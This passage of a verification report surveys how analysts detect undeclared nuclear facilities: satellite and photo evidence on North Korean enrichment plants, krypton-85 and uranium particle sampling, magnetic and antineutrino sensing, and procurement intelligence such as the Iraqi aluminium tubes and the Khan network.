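Other analysts disagreed. 38 North's *Much Ado About Kangson* (2018) thought that the location in particular pointed to some other purpose. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, made a more detailed case in 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020). Walls and monuments prove little, he argued, because many important North Korean institutions have them. He noted that the roof had already been melting snow in January 2003, when workers were still fitting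 out the interior. He also listed things that an enrichment plant should have and that he could not find:

- air conditioning units like those visible at Yongbyon and at Pakistan's Kahuta plant, which used the same type of centrifuge;
- workshops for assembling and repairing centrifuges;
- deliveries of uranium hexafluoride, which he put at 40 to 60 cylinders a year for a plant at full capacity. A UN panel had reported that governments watching the site had noted none.

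The building also seemed to have a heavy upper floor, and Heinonen thought it unlikely that anyone would put centrifuges on or under one. He concluded that Kangson probably made centrifuge parts, and that only an inspection could settle the matter.

Nobody has inspected Kangson. Between February and early April 2024, the IAEA watched builders add an annex to its main hall. That September, North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un among rows of centrifuges, without naming the place. In NK Pro's *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024), Sam Lair, a colleague of Lewis, said that the outer walls in one photograph lined up well with the new construction. In *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that November, Grossi found the photographs consistent with the main building and the annex, and referred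 to "an undeclared enrichment facility at Kangson".

Some experts still thought that Kim might have been at Yongbyon or a third site, according to Daily NK's *Kangson conundrum*. The match is not conclusive, because it depends on comparing the inside of a room with the outside of a building. But it is much stronger evidence than a warm roof, because the photographs show centrifuges and appeared only months after the annex was built.

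### The new building at Yongbyon

Analysts watched the next plant from its foundations up. CSIS's *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, sets out the sequence:

- In mid-December 2024 workers dug large square holes of the kind used for the footings of big buildings.
- By April 2025 a two-storey steel frame with a large central hall was going up, along with a security wall.
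- By early June 2025 the outside was largely complete, and two small fuel tanks stood next to it.
- By April 2026 the site had a probable standby generator and a line of electricity pylons, and work on the interior seemed to be continuing.

Grossi told the IAEA's board in June 2025 that the building resembled Kangson. CSIS measured it at about 120 by 48 metres, against 115 by 52 at Kangson. Lewis and Lair measured its central hall at about 95 metres long, close to the 93-metre halls they found at Yongbyon's existing plant and at Kahuta, whose director had helped North Korea set up its programme. In March 2026 Grossi added that the building's power supply and cooling capacity were also similar to Kangson's. This is hard to reconcile with Heinonen's failure to find cooling units at Kangson.

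The argument that the new building was an enrichment plant was still indirect, because it was based on the building's resemblance to Kangson, and no inspector had confirmed what Kangson was. CSIS cautioned that none of the official statements confirmed the building's purpose.

Photographs again provided evidence that satellite images could not. On 3 June 2026 state media showed Kim walking between centrifuges at a new plant, again without saying where it was. Five days later Grossi told the board that the interior was consistent with the new building at Yongbyon (Davenport 2026, *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*). In a report dated 28 August, the IAEA identified the building as Yongbyon's second enrichment facility. The agency had compared the photographs with satellite images taken during construction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA exposes secret new Pyonyang's uranium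 plant built to boost warheads*. The IAEA also reported indications that enrichment had begun in the Kangson annex in January.

The satellite images had shown the building's location, size, construction dates and power supply. The IAEA learned from the photographs that the building had centrifuges on both floors, arranged in cascades (groups connected by pipes), and could hold up to 28 cascades. North Korea was evidently willing to put centrifuges on an upper floor, which is surprising given Heinonen's argument about Kangson that a designer would not.

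Even with both kinds of picture, analysts disagree about how much the plant can make. 38 North's *North Korea’s Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,600 centrifuges. Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC* summarises an analysis that puts the number at about 9,184, enough for around 160 kg of weapons-grade HEU a year. Both estimates assume 28 cascades, but the first assumes about 164 centrifuges in each and the second about 328.

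The IAEA could not confirm the number, performance or operating rate of the centrifuges, according to Financial News (2026). Grossi had said in Seoul in April that any increase in output was "not easy to calculate" without a visit, as Euronews (2026) reported.

Builders began another extension to Yongbyon's original enrichment plant in mid-September 2026 and finished the outside by late October, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). NK Pro reported the work in September, two months before the IAEA announced it (Zwirko, *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site*, 2026). Because the outside took only about six weeks, an analyst needs a clear image at least every few weeks to see such a building before the roof goes on. Commercial satellites can easily provide that at a site that people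 already watch.

### Searching with software

Nobody can study a whole country that closely by eye, which makes machine learning attractive. A program could learn from images of known plants and flag similar buildings elsewhere. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* lists identifying likely centrifuge production sites as one way AI could help verifiers.

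Such a program would have few examples to learn from, because the world has few centrifuge plants. It might do well in North Korea, where the halls share a common length, but its success would partly reflect the habits of that country's designers, and another state could use a different layout.

A program that searches satellite images for enrichment plants would also need an extremely low false alarm rate. Suppose that a country has 100,000 industrial buildings, three of them enrichment plants, and that the program recognises 90% of real plants and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would probably find two or three of the plants, along with about 1,000 other buildings. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would still leave about 100 false alarms. Analysts could check a list that short against other evidence, so the program would save them a lot of searching, but a flag alone would be a weak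 reason to accuse anyone.

### Underground sites and unclear purposes

Putting a plant underground hides its roof and halls. Satellites can still photograph tunnel entrances, piles of excavated rock, power lines and ventilation openings, but these give little idea of what the tunnels are for. In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was building a nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ni. US inspectors who visited in 1999 found a large, empty tunnel complex. CSIS cites the case as a reason not to call any North Korean site nuclear without an independent on-site inspection.

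Buildings on the surface can be just as hard to interpret. Kangson stood beside a main road for more than 15 years before anyone identified it publicly. The IAEA acknowledged in its 2024 report that without access it could not confirm whether North Korea's facilities were operating or what the work inside them was for.

There is no agreed count of North Korea's enrichment sites. South Korea's unification minister said in September 2025 that there were four, according to PBS's *North Korea unveils new facility to produce fuel for nuclear weapons*. In November 2026, The Korea Times listed three, at Yongbyon, Kangson and Kusong.

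## Detecting gases, particles and radiation from a distance

From above, a reprocessing plant or a small centrifuge plant can look like an ordinary factory. But reprocessing releases gas, centrifuge plants occasionally leak uranium, and the wind carries both away from the site. A verifier with the right instruments might therefore detect a plant without knowing where it is. The chance of detection depends mainly on how much escapes and how much of the same substance is already in the air.

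### Krypton-85 from reprocessing

Krypton-85 forms when atoms split in a reactor, and it stays sealed in the fuel until reprocessing releases it. Rain does not wash it out of the air, so only radioactive decay removes it, with a half-life of 10.8 years. Schoeppner (2018), in *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*, puts the release at 128 terabecquerels (128 trillion decays a second) or more for each significant quantity of plutonium, and about 9 grams of the gas produce that much activity.

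The United States and Britain began using krypton-85 to study the Soviet programme soon after the Second World War. American scientists practised by measuring the gas from their own plutonium plant at Hanford, and British Canberra bombers then collected air over the Soviet Union, usually from above 6 km. In the 1980s, independent American scientists estimated total Soviet plutonium production from published measurements. Because the United States and the Soviet Union had released nearly all the krypton-85 in the atmosphere, the scientists could take the total, correct it for decay and subtract the American share. The method gave only a national total and did not locate any plants.

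To measure krypton-85, technicians dry an air sample and pass it over very cold charcoal, which holds the krypton. They warm the charcoal, collect the gas and count its decays. German scientists have typically used about 10 cubic metres of air, collected over a week, though 200 litres can be enough. Detectors that trap single atoms with lasers could need only a litre or two of air and a few hours, but they were still in development in 2018.

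These instruments can detect as little as 0.001 to 0.01 becquerels (decays per second) in a cubic metre of air, but every cubic metre already contains more than a hundred times as much, left over from decades of reprocessing. Schoeppner, in *Detecting Clandestine Reprocessing Activities in the Middle East*, gives the level in the Northern Hemisphere as 1.36 becquerels in 2010 and assumes a measurement error of 3%. He counts a sample as suspicious if it exceeds the normal level by two standard deviations, so a plume has to add at least 0.08 becquerels. It has to add more downwind of a large civilian plant, where the normal level fluctuates. When he wrote, La Hague in France and Sellafield in England produced over 90% of the world's emissions.

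Releases of krypton-85 have roughly balanced its decay since about 2005. Sellafield stopped reprocessing in 2022, but La Hague continues. *On a Liquid Krypton TPC for double positron decay searches* (2026) still describes the atmospheric level as stable, and names krypton-85 as the main obstacle to building a particle detector from atmospheric krypton.

The smallest operation that a station can detect grows quickly with distance, as Schoeppner's figures for two known plants show:

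| Distance from the plant | Smallest detectable rate of plutonium separation | Time to separate 8 kg at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 km (Karlsruhe, Germany) | 2 g a week | about 80 years |
| 5 km (Karlsruhe) | 40 g a week | about 4 years |
| 40 km (Karlsruhe) | 200 g a week | about a year |
| 60 km (Tokai, Japan) | 6,300 g a week | about 10 days |
| 130 km (Karlsruhe) | 1,000 g a week | about 2 months |

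The Tokai figure doesn't fit the others because local winds matter as well as distance. Wind also causes stations to miss plants well above these limits. Scientists used weekly samples taken around Karlsruhe from 1985 to 1988 to calculate the chance of detecting a plant that separates 8 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a week. The chance in any one week was 80% to 90% within a kilometre, 70% at 5 km, 40% at 39 km and 15% at 130 km. The false alarm rate was below 3.5% at distances up to 40 km, which still allows nearly two false alarms a year from each station.

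Plumes from North Korea's plant at Yongbyon are hard to detect from a distance because the terrain and winds keep them close to the site. Schoeppner simulated a campaign there that separates 8 kg of plutonium every two months. A detector in Pyongyang, about 100 km away, would detect it on about 15% of the days when the plant released gas, and detectors abroad would probably never detect it. This may explain why, in an unusual case of cooperation in the 1990s, Russian intelligence brought detection equipment supplied by the CIA into the Russian embassy in Pyongyang. Outside experts have assumed that the equipment measured krypton-85.

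Krypton-85 is better suited to checking that a known plant has stopped operating. For Israel's plant at Dimona, Schoeppner found that two or three stations in the most common wind directions would give nearly constant coverage. A single station in south-western Jordan would detect the plant on only about 10% of days, assuming the plant separates 18 kg of plutonium a year.

An operator could try to capture the krypton. Laboratories have captured 99% or more of it, but Schoeppner believed that no plant was doing this routinely, and he expected a first attempt to be prone to sudden leaks. Even so, because capture is possible, failing to detect a plume is weaker evidence than detecting one.

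Reprocessing also puts tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, into waste water. Ordinary water contains 0.1 to 0.9 becquerels of tritium per litre, while samples from the Rhône beside France's Marcoule nuclear site contained 20 to 50. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995) described monitoring waterways over a wide area as more practical than monitoring the air. But a 1999 IAEA study concluded that water samples would probably reveal nothing unless the plant discharged straight into a river or lake.

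### Xenon from reactors

Radioactive xenon also forms when atoms split, but it decays much faster than krypton-85, so hardly any is left by the time a plant reprocesses the fuel. Radioactive xenon in the air therefore points to a running reactor or a recent nuclear explosion. In the autumn of 1944, American aircraft took air samples over Germany to look for a working reactor, which Germany did not have.

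Because xenon decays quickly, it does not build up in the atmosphere. *Nuclear safeguards and non proliferation* (2021), from the European safeguards research association ESARDA, gives the background of xenon-133 in the northern hemisphere as a few thousandths of a becquerel per cubic metre, several hundred times lower than that of krypton-85. Detectors can therefore pick up xenon from thousands of kilometres away. The monitoring system for the nuclear test ban relies on this. Its designers judged that 40 xenon stations, typically 1,000 to 2,000 km apart, could detect unusual releases anywhere in the world.

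*Krypton-85 and Radioxenon*, by Schlosser, Heidmann and colleagues, describes xenon-133 as a possible indicator of secret reactors as well as secret nuclear tests. However, power reactors and medical isotope factories release it too. Analysts can compare several xenon isotopes to tell a reactor from an explosion, but a secret reactor and a declared one may release much the same mixture. Xenon would be most useful in a region without declared reactors. Elsewhere, a secret reactor's waste heat is probably a better clue.

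### Uranium particles from enrichment

If uranium hexafluoride leaks from an enrichment plant, it reacts with water vapour to form hydrofluoric acid and a fine dust called uranyl fluoride. Kemp told MIT News that the acid is useless for detection from a distance because it reacts with the first soil, wall or tree it touches. The dust lasts longer, and he described its chemical form as unique to uranium processing.

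That would distinguish it from natural uranium, but not from the dust of a declared uranium plant. The National Research Council was also less confident that the chemical form would last. It noted that the uranium compounds soon turn into ones that occur in nature, after which only an unnatural proportion of uranium-235 distinguishes the particles. Laboratories can measure that proportion in less than a billionth of a gram of uranium, so the main problem is getting a particle onto a filter.

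Centrifuge plants release very few particles. Habib points out that their machines and pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so a small leak lets air in rather than uranium out. Using data from commercial plants, the IAEA's 1999 study estimated that a plant making 25 kg of HEU a year would release between 0.01 and 1 gram of it, or at most one part in 25,000. A burst pipe could release far more, but verifiers cannot rely on one occurring.

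### The 1999 study of the Middle East

The IAEA study asked whether a network of air-sampling stations could find such plants when nobody knew where to look. This is called wide-area environmental sampling. The study took a million square kilometres covering parts of Iran, Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. It then narrowed the search to places with the following:

- a road or railway within 1 km;
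- a power line within 10 km;
- a town of at least 5,000 people within 20 km.

Only 15% of the land, or 150,000 square kilometres, met all these conditions. The study called this the primary focus area and calculated how much of it 26 stations could cover:

| | Reprocessing plant | Centrifuge plant |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 8 kg of plutonium a year | 25 kg of HEU a year |
| What the stations look for | Krypton-85 | A change in the ratio of uranium isotopes |
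| Assumed release | Scaled down from Sellafield | 1 gram of HEU a year, the upper estimate |
| Share of the focus area covered | 85% | 2% |
| Land covered | about 127,500 km² | about 3,000 km² |

The large difference in coverage arises because krypton-85 is millions of times more radioactive than HEU, gram for gram, and stays in the air while dust settles. The uranium also has to be distinguished from the natural uranium present in dust everywhere. The weight of material released explains little of the difference, since the reprocessing plant releases about 9 grams of krypton-85 a year and the centrifuge plant up to 1 gram of uranium.

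"Covered" meant that there was at least a 95% chance of one station detecting at least one weekly release. The study also allowed a false alarm rate of 5% per weekly release, which could apply to the network as a whole or to each station's weekly sample. A network-wide rate would give 52 × 0.05, or 2.6 false alarms a year. A rate for each of the 26 stations would give 26 × 52 × 0.05, or about 68 a year, with at least one in about three weeks out of four. A verifier could probably look into two or three alarms a year, but more than one a week would be hard to sustain if each meant asking a government for access.

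The result for reprocessing also depends on the secret plant being in the focus area. Doubling the permitted distances from roads, power lines and towns would roughly double both that area and the number of stations. The National Research Council concluded that a network could find secret reprocessing at reasonable cost in limited regions such as the Middle East. It thought the method was practical for detecting enrichment only over areas as small as the Korean peninsula.

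Two field trials around reprocessing plants supported the study's findings. However, according to ESARDA, the Additional Protocol bars the IAEA from seeking access for wide-area sampling until the agency's board has approved the method and the procedures.

Since 1973, Germany's radiation protection office has run a network that samples the air for krypton-85, with weekly samples from 26 sites in Germany and abroad over the years, according to *20 years of Krypton-85 measurements revisited* by Brander, Ross and colleagues. The network shows that such measurements can be routine, but its stations are much too far apart to search a region for small plants.

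### Air samples from random places

Later studies were more pessimistic about fixed stations. Schoeppner considers a hypothetical krypton-85 network for Europe that would need hundreds of stations, spaced 300 km apart. If they cost as much as test-ban stations, each would take $1 million to $2 million to build and $100,000 to $200,000 a year to run.

He proposes using small aircraft or drones to take samples at places chosen at random each day. The number of samples depends on the plant's footprint, meaning the area where its krypton-85 stands out from the background. If the footprint is a and the search area is A, one random sample has a chance of a ÷ A of falling inside it. To reach an overall detection probability P within d days, the verifier needs n samples a day:

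n = ln(1 − P) ÷ [d × ln(1 − a ÷ A)]

A plant that separates 8 kg of plutonium a month has an average footprint of about 23,000 square kilometres. In a search area of 10 million square kilometres, roughly the size of the United States, each sample has a 0.23% chance of falling within that footprint. A 90% chance of detection requires about 1,000 samples, or 33 a day for 30 days. Schoeppner's own estimate, for areas where the background varies moderately, is about 50 samples a day.

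For a plant that takes a year to separate 8 kg, the estimate rises to about 150 a day. The verifier has twelve times as long to find it, but steady emissions from such a small plant become indistinguishable from background levels within a short distance.

These numbers come with many false alarms. If the background is normally distributed, about 2.3% of samples containing only background will exceed the threshold of two standard deviations, which at 50 samples a day means about one false alarm a day. Schoeppner suggests taking another sample at the same place the next day, and asking operators of plants such as La Hague to publish their emissions so that analysts can recognise the plumes.

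Nobody has shown that detecting reprocessing plants by their krypton-85 emissions would work in practice. Schoeppner tested the idea by simulating plumes from 16 hypothetical plants using weather data from 2010. In an earlier, less hopeful paper, *Present and future potential of krypton-85*, he and Alexander Glaser concluded that, at a feasible cost, verifiers could detect only plants separating at least 8 kg of plutonium a week. The disagreement seems to be partly about how many samples a day are feasible.

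Ending civilian reprocessing would help verifiers more than any new detector now in prospect. Schoeppner estimates that they would need only 40% as many samples ten years after emissions stopped, and 10% as many after thirty years.

### Kemp's cheap sensors and his doubts about them

None of this helps much with centrifuge plants. In 2018 Kemp suggested placing large numbers of cheap sensors around a country to detect uranyl fluoride. Each would be a sealed, solar-powered box about as simple as a small weather station. A fan would blow air over a sensor that responds to the bond between uranium and fluorine, and the box would send an alert if the sensor detected any.

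Analysts would then use weather records to trace the particles to their source. If they could narrow it down to a few buildings or city blocks, the IAEA could ask to look inside. The method would be faster than sending filters to a laboratory, which would help especially if the dust loses its distinctive chemical form.

The sensor did not exist when Kemp described it. He told MIT News that it would need exceedingly high sensitivity and that the particles' aerosol form made the task harder. Tiny releases would also remain a problem even if the boxes were cheap. With 26 stations covering only 2% of the focus area at the highest assumed release, a network would need far more than 26 boxes or much more sensitive ones.

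Two years earlier, Kemp (2016) had found in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* that nobody had yet deployed a robust detection system. He blamed high costs, detector limitations, uncertainty about the signals and the ease of countermeasures. He thought more research could improve the chances of catching a secret programme, but that long-term verification of nuclear agreements would have to rely on other methods because of possible countermeasures.

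The two positions are compatible. A new sensor might well detect a programme whose managers had not prepared for it, but a treaty has to work for decades, which gives a cheating state time to adapt.

### Magnetic fields from centrifuge motors

A centrifuge plant might also be detectable from a distance even if it leaks nothing. Its motors run on alternating current at a much higher frequency than the mains, and this current creates a changing magnetic field. Habib calculated how far away a sensitive magnetometer could detect the field from P-2 centrifuges, assuming a frequency of about 4,000 hertz.

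The main natural interference at that frequency comes from lightning, including storms hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. After filtering out the strongest pulses, Habib estimated that a detector could recognise a field of between 1.3 and 13 femtotesla, depending on the local noise. That is billions of times weaker than the Earth's own field. The calculation gave these ranges:

| Number of centrifuges | Range without a metal casing | Range with a thin aluminium casing |
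|---|---|---|
| 100 | 650 m to 1.4 km | 40 to 100 m |
| 1,000 | 1 to 2.1 km | 70 to 150 m |
| 10,000 | 1.4 to 3.1 km | 100 to 220 m |

A plant ten times larger is detectable only about one and a half times as far away. The motors do not run in step, so their fields partly cancel out and the total field grows with the square root of the number of motors. That field weakens with the cube of distance, so better electronics would add little range.

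The right-hand column is probably closer to reality, because real centrifuges have metal casings. With a thick casing, the range falls below 10 metres. Habib also left out interference from factories and cities, where a hidden plant might well be. Habib concluded that long-range detection is impossible.

The experimental evidence is slight. Habib tested the model on a computer's fan motor and found that its field weakened with distance almost exactly as predicted, but took no measurements beyond 28 cm. In a second experiment, Habib looked for traces of a small motor in the power supply, running it at 400 cycles a second and measuring the mains less than a metre away. Electrical noise increased across the spectrum, but no distinct signal appeared at the motor's frequency.

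### Antineutrinos

Reactors emit antineutrinos, particles produced when the fragments of split atoms decay. Antineutrinos pass through walls, rock and the Earth itself, so no operator can block them. They pass through detectors almost as easily, so a detector has to be large, or close to the reactor, to catch enough of them.

*Detectability of Covert Fissile Material Production in Nuclear Fusion Reactors* (Glaser, Goldston and Huber, 2025) applies the idea to a declared fusion power plant. Fusion joins light atoms and normally uses no uranium or plutonium. But it produces many neutrons, and an operator could secretly expose uranium-238 to them to make plutonium. Some of the uranium atoms would split in the process and give off antineutrinos.

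The calculation places a one-tonne detector made of light-emitting plastic 25 metres from a 1,500 MW fusion reactor. When an antineutrino hits a proton in the plastic, it produces a positron and a neutron, whose paired signals help distinguish the antineutrino from most other radiation. The calculation's background includes antineutrinos from the reactor's own radioactive parts and false signals from cosmic rays. The signal from making 8 kg of plutonium in 30 days would still stand out clearly against this background.

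They then calculated the most plutonium that an operator could have made if the detector found nothing. They allowed a false alarm rate of 1%, so a monthly test would give one false alarm about every eight years. They give the chance of detection as 95% in the text and 99% in the table of results:

| Observation time | Limit with a lead-lithium reactor lining | Limit with a molten salt lining |
|---|---|---|
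| 30 days | 0.9 kg | 2.4 kg |
| 180 days | 2.6 kg | 6.9 kg |
| 360 days | 3.7 kg | 9.9 kg |
| 1,800 days | 8.5 kg | 22.5 kg |

With longer observation, the detector can detect lower daily production rates, but the total that could be produced undetected keeps growing. The detector could rule out the production of 8 kg for up to 1,609 days with the lead-lithium lining and 237 days with molten salt. After that, inspectors would need other evidence.

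Antineutrino detection would be a poor way to search for hidden plants. The signal weakens with the square of distance, so at 2.5 km it would be 10,000 times weaker than at 25 metres, and a detector would need about 10,000 tonnes of plastic to catch as many antineutrinos as a one-tonne detector at 25 metres. A 250 MW plutonium reactor would produce a stronger signal than the fusion plant in this example, but a one-tonne detector would still have a range of only roughly 50 metres. Inspectors would have to know about the reactor already and have permission to work beside it.

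Physicists have used a small mobile detector of the kind Glaser and colleagues modelled to detect antineutrinos from an ordinary reactor. The fusion result is still a calculation, because there is no commercial fusion plant to test it on.

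## Following purchases, raw materials and people

A state has to find uranium, order equipment and hire staff years before a plant starts running. Miners, suppliers, shipping agents and customs officers all take part, and any of them may keep records or talk. From these records and accounts, an analyst may learn of a programme before there is a building to photograph. Sensors can pick up gas or dust only once the plant is running, and a small centrifuge plant may never release enough to detect.

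### Uranium supply

Both routes to a bomb start with tonnes of natural uranium, and the National Research Council thought that satellites could easily identify the mines and mills that produce it. If states declared all their uranium mines, as those with an Additional Protocol already do, any undeclared uranium mine would be suspicious. Inspectors could visit a random sample of mines in districts with uranium ore to check that they were not secretly producing uranium. The Council also suggested applying safeguards to yellowcake, so that a state could not easily divert it from a known mill to a secret conversion plant.

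Uranium is less useful as a clue in a country with a large nuclear industry. South Africa had thousands of people openly mining, converting and enriching uranium while it secretly built six bombs.

A state without its own ore must import uranium, and an intelligence agency may learn of the deal. In the 1980s, for example, American agencies heard that Libya had obtained yellowcake from Niger in 1978. Inspectors confirmed this after Libya opened its programme, according to *Case Study*, a chapter on Libya by a US presidential commission on weapons intelligence.

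In October 2002 American agencies obtained documents describing a similar sale to Iraq. They gave copies to the IAEA the following February, and within a month it had established that the documents were forgeries. An American officer had also looked into a report that uranium bound for Iraq was in two warehouses in Benin. The warehouses seemed to contain only bales of cotton, but nobody had brought a radiation detector, so the visit could not rule out uranium underneath.

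Uranium found in one country can also reveal work in another. In *North Korea's Long Path to Uranium Enrichment Capacity* (2020), Heinonen, the former safeguards chief, describes a delivery of uranium hexafluoride from North Korea to Libya, through Pakistan, around 2000. North Korea had never admitted making the compound, so finding it in Libya was evidence of a conversion plant that nobody had seen.

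### What trade records can show

To interpret purchases, an analyst needs to know what the suspected process requires. *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) lists supplies that might limit North Korea's ability to build more centrifuges, including special steel and aluminium alloys, ring magnets, bearings, vacuum equipment, flow meters and frequency converters, which control the speed of electric motors. Ordinary factories use most of these things too. An analyst therefore looks for several items that fit the same machine, in matching quantities, since thousands of centrifuge casings are of little use without thousands of bearings.

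Refused orders can be as informative as completed ones, because the supplier still knows what the customer wanted. North Korea tried to buy two frequency converters from a Japanese firm in 1999 and three more in 2003, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Assessing North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Capabilities*. The second attempt suggests that North Korea still needed converters and could not make them itself.

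Customs records are only as accurate as the declarations they are based on. In a case dating from 2022, a vacuum furnace suitable for melting uranium travelled from Spain to North Korea through Mexico, South Africa and China under false customs codes, according to NK News' *North Korea smuggled nuclear weapons equipment from Spain* (2025). A search of trade statistics for furnaces could easily have missed it.

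Even a complete list of purchases does not show that the buyer can make the equipment work. In 1999, American analysts estimated that Libya could have a nuclear weapon in 2015. After learning of its purchases, they judged in 2001 that it could have one as early as 2007. Inspectors later found that Libya was far from being able to meet the 2007 date. In *Case Study*, the commission thought that analysts had confused buying parts with being able to use them, perhaps because so much of their intelligence was about purchases.

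### Two orders for aluminium tubes

In the early 2000s Iraq and North Korea each tried to buy thousands of aluminium tubes, and the CIA took both attempts as evidence of a centrifuge programme. It was right about North Korea but wrong about Iraq, which wanted the tubes for rockets.

Iraq wanted 60,000 tubes made of a very strong alloy. UN rules barred it from importing them because they could have nuclear uses. In April 2001 the CIA wrote that such tubes had little use except in enrichment, where they would serve as rotors, the spinning part of a centrifuge. The Defense Intelligence Agency (2001) thought the tubes might be for rockets but found them consistent with Iraq's earlier rotor designs. It pointed to their very precise dimensions and their anodised surface, a hard oxide coating that it expected to protect a rotor from damage.

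The US Department of Energy's *Iraq* (2002), an intelligence note written six months before the American invasion, argued that rockets were the more likely use:

- In 1996 Iraq had declared a stock of more than 65,000 tubes of the same alloy and dimensions, for an 81 mm rocket. IAEA inspectors had visited the factory and found that it was making the rockets.
- Iraq was testing the tubes with internal pressure, which is how burning fuel strains a rocket casing. A centrifuge maker would be expected to spin them.
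- Anodising is standard in rockets, where it stops aluminium parts from damaging each other during launch. A centrifuge does not need it, and it could even cause problems.
- Iraq was no more secretive about these orders than about its other military purchases.

The department's analysts had raised further objections in 2001. The tubes were much narrower than the rotor that Iraq had tested in 1990, and their walls were far thicker than those of known aluminium rotors. An order that large also implied a plan to mass-produce centrifuges, but the analysts had seen no matching orders for other centrifuge parts.

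The tubes' precision was the best argument that they were meant for centrifuges, because the tolerances seemed tighter than a rocket needed. American rocket engineers explained that inexperienced designers often ask for more precision than necessary. In early 2003 the IAEA found records that supported this explanation. Iraqi engineers had been trying to improve the rocket without redesigning it, and each request to their ministry for a change in tolerances matched a change in the orders sent to suppliers. The CIA's weaker argument was that Iraq's willingness to pay up to $17.50 a tube suggested a special project, but an American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a similar tube.

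The evidence available before the war therefore favoured rockets. Yet even the Department of Energy believed that other indicators, taken together, showed an intention to revive the nuclear weapons programme. American agencies had noted Iraqi attempts to buy items such as magnets, balancing machines and machine tools. After the invasion, investigators found no revived programme. A country with a large arms industry will buy many of the items on any list of centrifuge parts, so even many suspicious purchases are weak evidence unless they fit together.

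North Korea's purchases pointed more clearly to uranium enrichment than Iraq's did. Albright (2007), in *North Korea's Alleged Large-Scale Enrichment Plant*, reported that North Korea's tubes, unlike Iraq's, matched a known centrifuge part, the outer casing of the Pakistani P-2. North Korea had also received about two dozen P-1 and P-2 centrifuges from Pakistan, and had acquired equipment suitable for feeding uranium gas into centrifuges and drawing it off.

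In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea had begun building a plant that could make enough highly enriched uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. Albright accepted that there was a small programme but thought the large plant probably did not exist. The tubes North Korea had bought were easy to obtain, and he knew of no large orders for the more sensitive parts. North Korea might have stored the tubes, bought them for another country or abandoned its plans.

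Later evidence seemed to support him. By 2008 North Korea had let American experts see tubes from a 150-tonne consignment, and they confirmed that it had not used them for centrifuges. In June 2009 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that there was still no convincing evidence of a large plant. In November 2010 Hecker saw the 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, far more than he and most other analysts had expected. Their casings seemed to be aluminium.

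| | Iraq | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Closest match for the tubes | Casing of a rocket it already made | Outer casing of a P-2 centrifuge |
| Centrifuges it was known to have had | A prototype with a much wider rotor, tested in 1990 | About two dozen P-1 and P-2 machines |
| Related purchases | Magnets and machine tools with many other uses | Uranium-handling equipment and attempts to buy frequency converters |
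| What outsiders later found | Rocket production | An enrichment plant |

In both cases sceptics pointed out that orders for other centrifuge parts were missing. They were right about Iraq, but in North Korea's case the absence of known orders was misleading. Heinonen cites a later analysis by Albright of purchases made around 2002 and 2003, which could have supplied material for 8,000 to 12,000 centrifuges. Yet Heinonen knew of no purchases of maraging steel, the strong alloy used for P-2 rotors. Hecker wrote in *What I Found in North Korea* that there was no evidence the country could make its own high-strength alloys, and that it had probably obtained what it needed through a far-reaching procurement network. If so, foreign agencies missed some of the most important orders.

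A better test was whether the tubes matched something the buyer was known to have. This test would have pointed to a rocket in Iraq and a centrifuge in North Korea, but it could not have shown how large North Korea's plant was or when it would be ready.

### The Khan network

North Korea's sample centrifuges came from the laboratory of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer. In the 1970s he had copied centrifuge designs while working for Urenco, a European enrichment company, and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment plant. He later sold designs and parts abroad. Iran received its first in 1987, but Iraq turned him down because it feared a trap, according to Wood and colleagues.

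Libya ordered a complete plant with 10,000 centrifuges from the A.Q. Khan network. *AQ Khan Redux*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, estimates that the order required about a million parts. The network divided the work among roughly half a dozen key workshops, according to Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said that a part might be designed in one country, made in another and shipped through a third. The Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology* describes how the network used false paperwork and chose countries with weak export controls.

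These methods made the network hard to see in trade records, but they required many people in many places, and intelligence agencies infiltrated it. In the 1990s British and American agencies had only scattered clues that Khan was offering nuclear technology for sale. By 2000 they knew that centrifuge equipment was on its way to Libya. By March 2002 the British had established that he was running the network through associates in Dubai and had production facilities in Malaysia.

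The agencies delayed acting so they could identify the rest of the network and its customers. Meanwhile, Libya kept receiving equipment, and in 2003 the two governments decided that waiting had become too dangerous.

The CIA had penetrated the Malaysian factory, and spy satellites followed a shipment from there to Dubai, according to OODA Loop. There the network relabelled the parts "used machinery" and transferred them to a German-owned ship, the BBC China. After the ship passed through the Suez Canal, the German government and the shipping company helped divert it to Italy. Officials boarded it in early October 2003 and found several thousand centrifuge components, as Deutsche Welle's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* reported. The cargo was not on the ship's manifest, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand*, so shipping data alone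 would not have revealed it.

That December, Libya announced it was giving up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. *Case Study* calls the seizure a critical factor but notes that Libya's lack of technical progress may also have contributed. The CIA's *Cooperation in Libya WMD* argues that detailed intelligence helped persuade the Libyans that they were unlikely to succeed.

The agencies did not detect every shipment, however. The seized consignment was the fourth from the Malaysian factory, according to RUSI. Business Recorder reported that another shipment reached Libya in March 2004 without American or British intelligence noticing.

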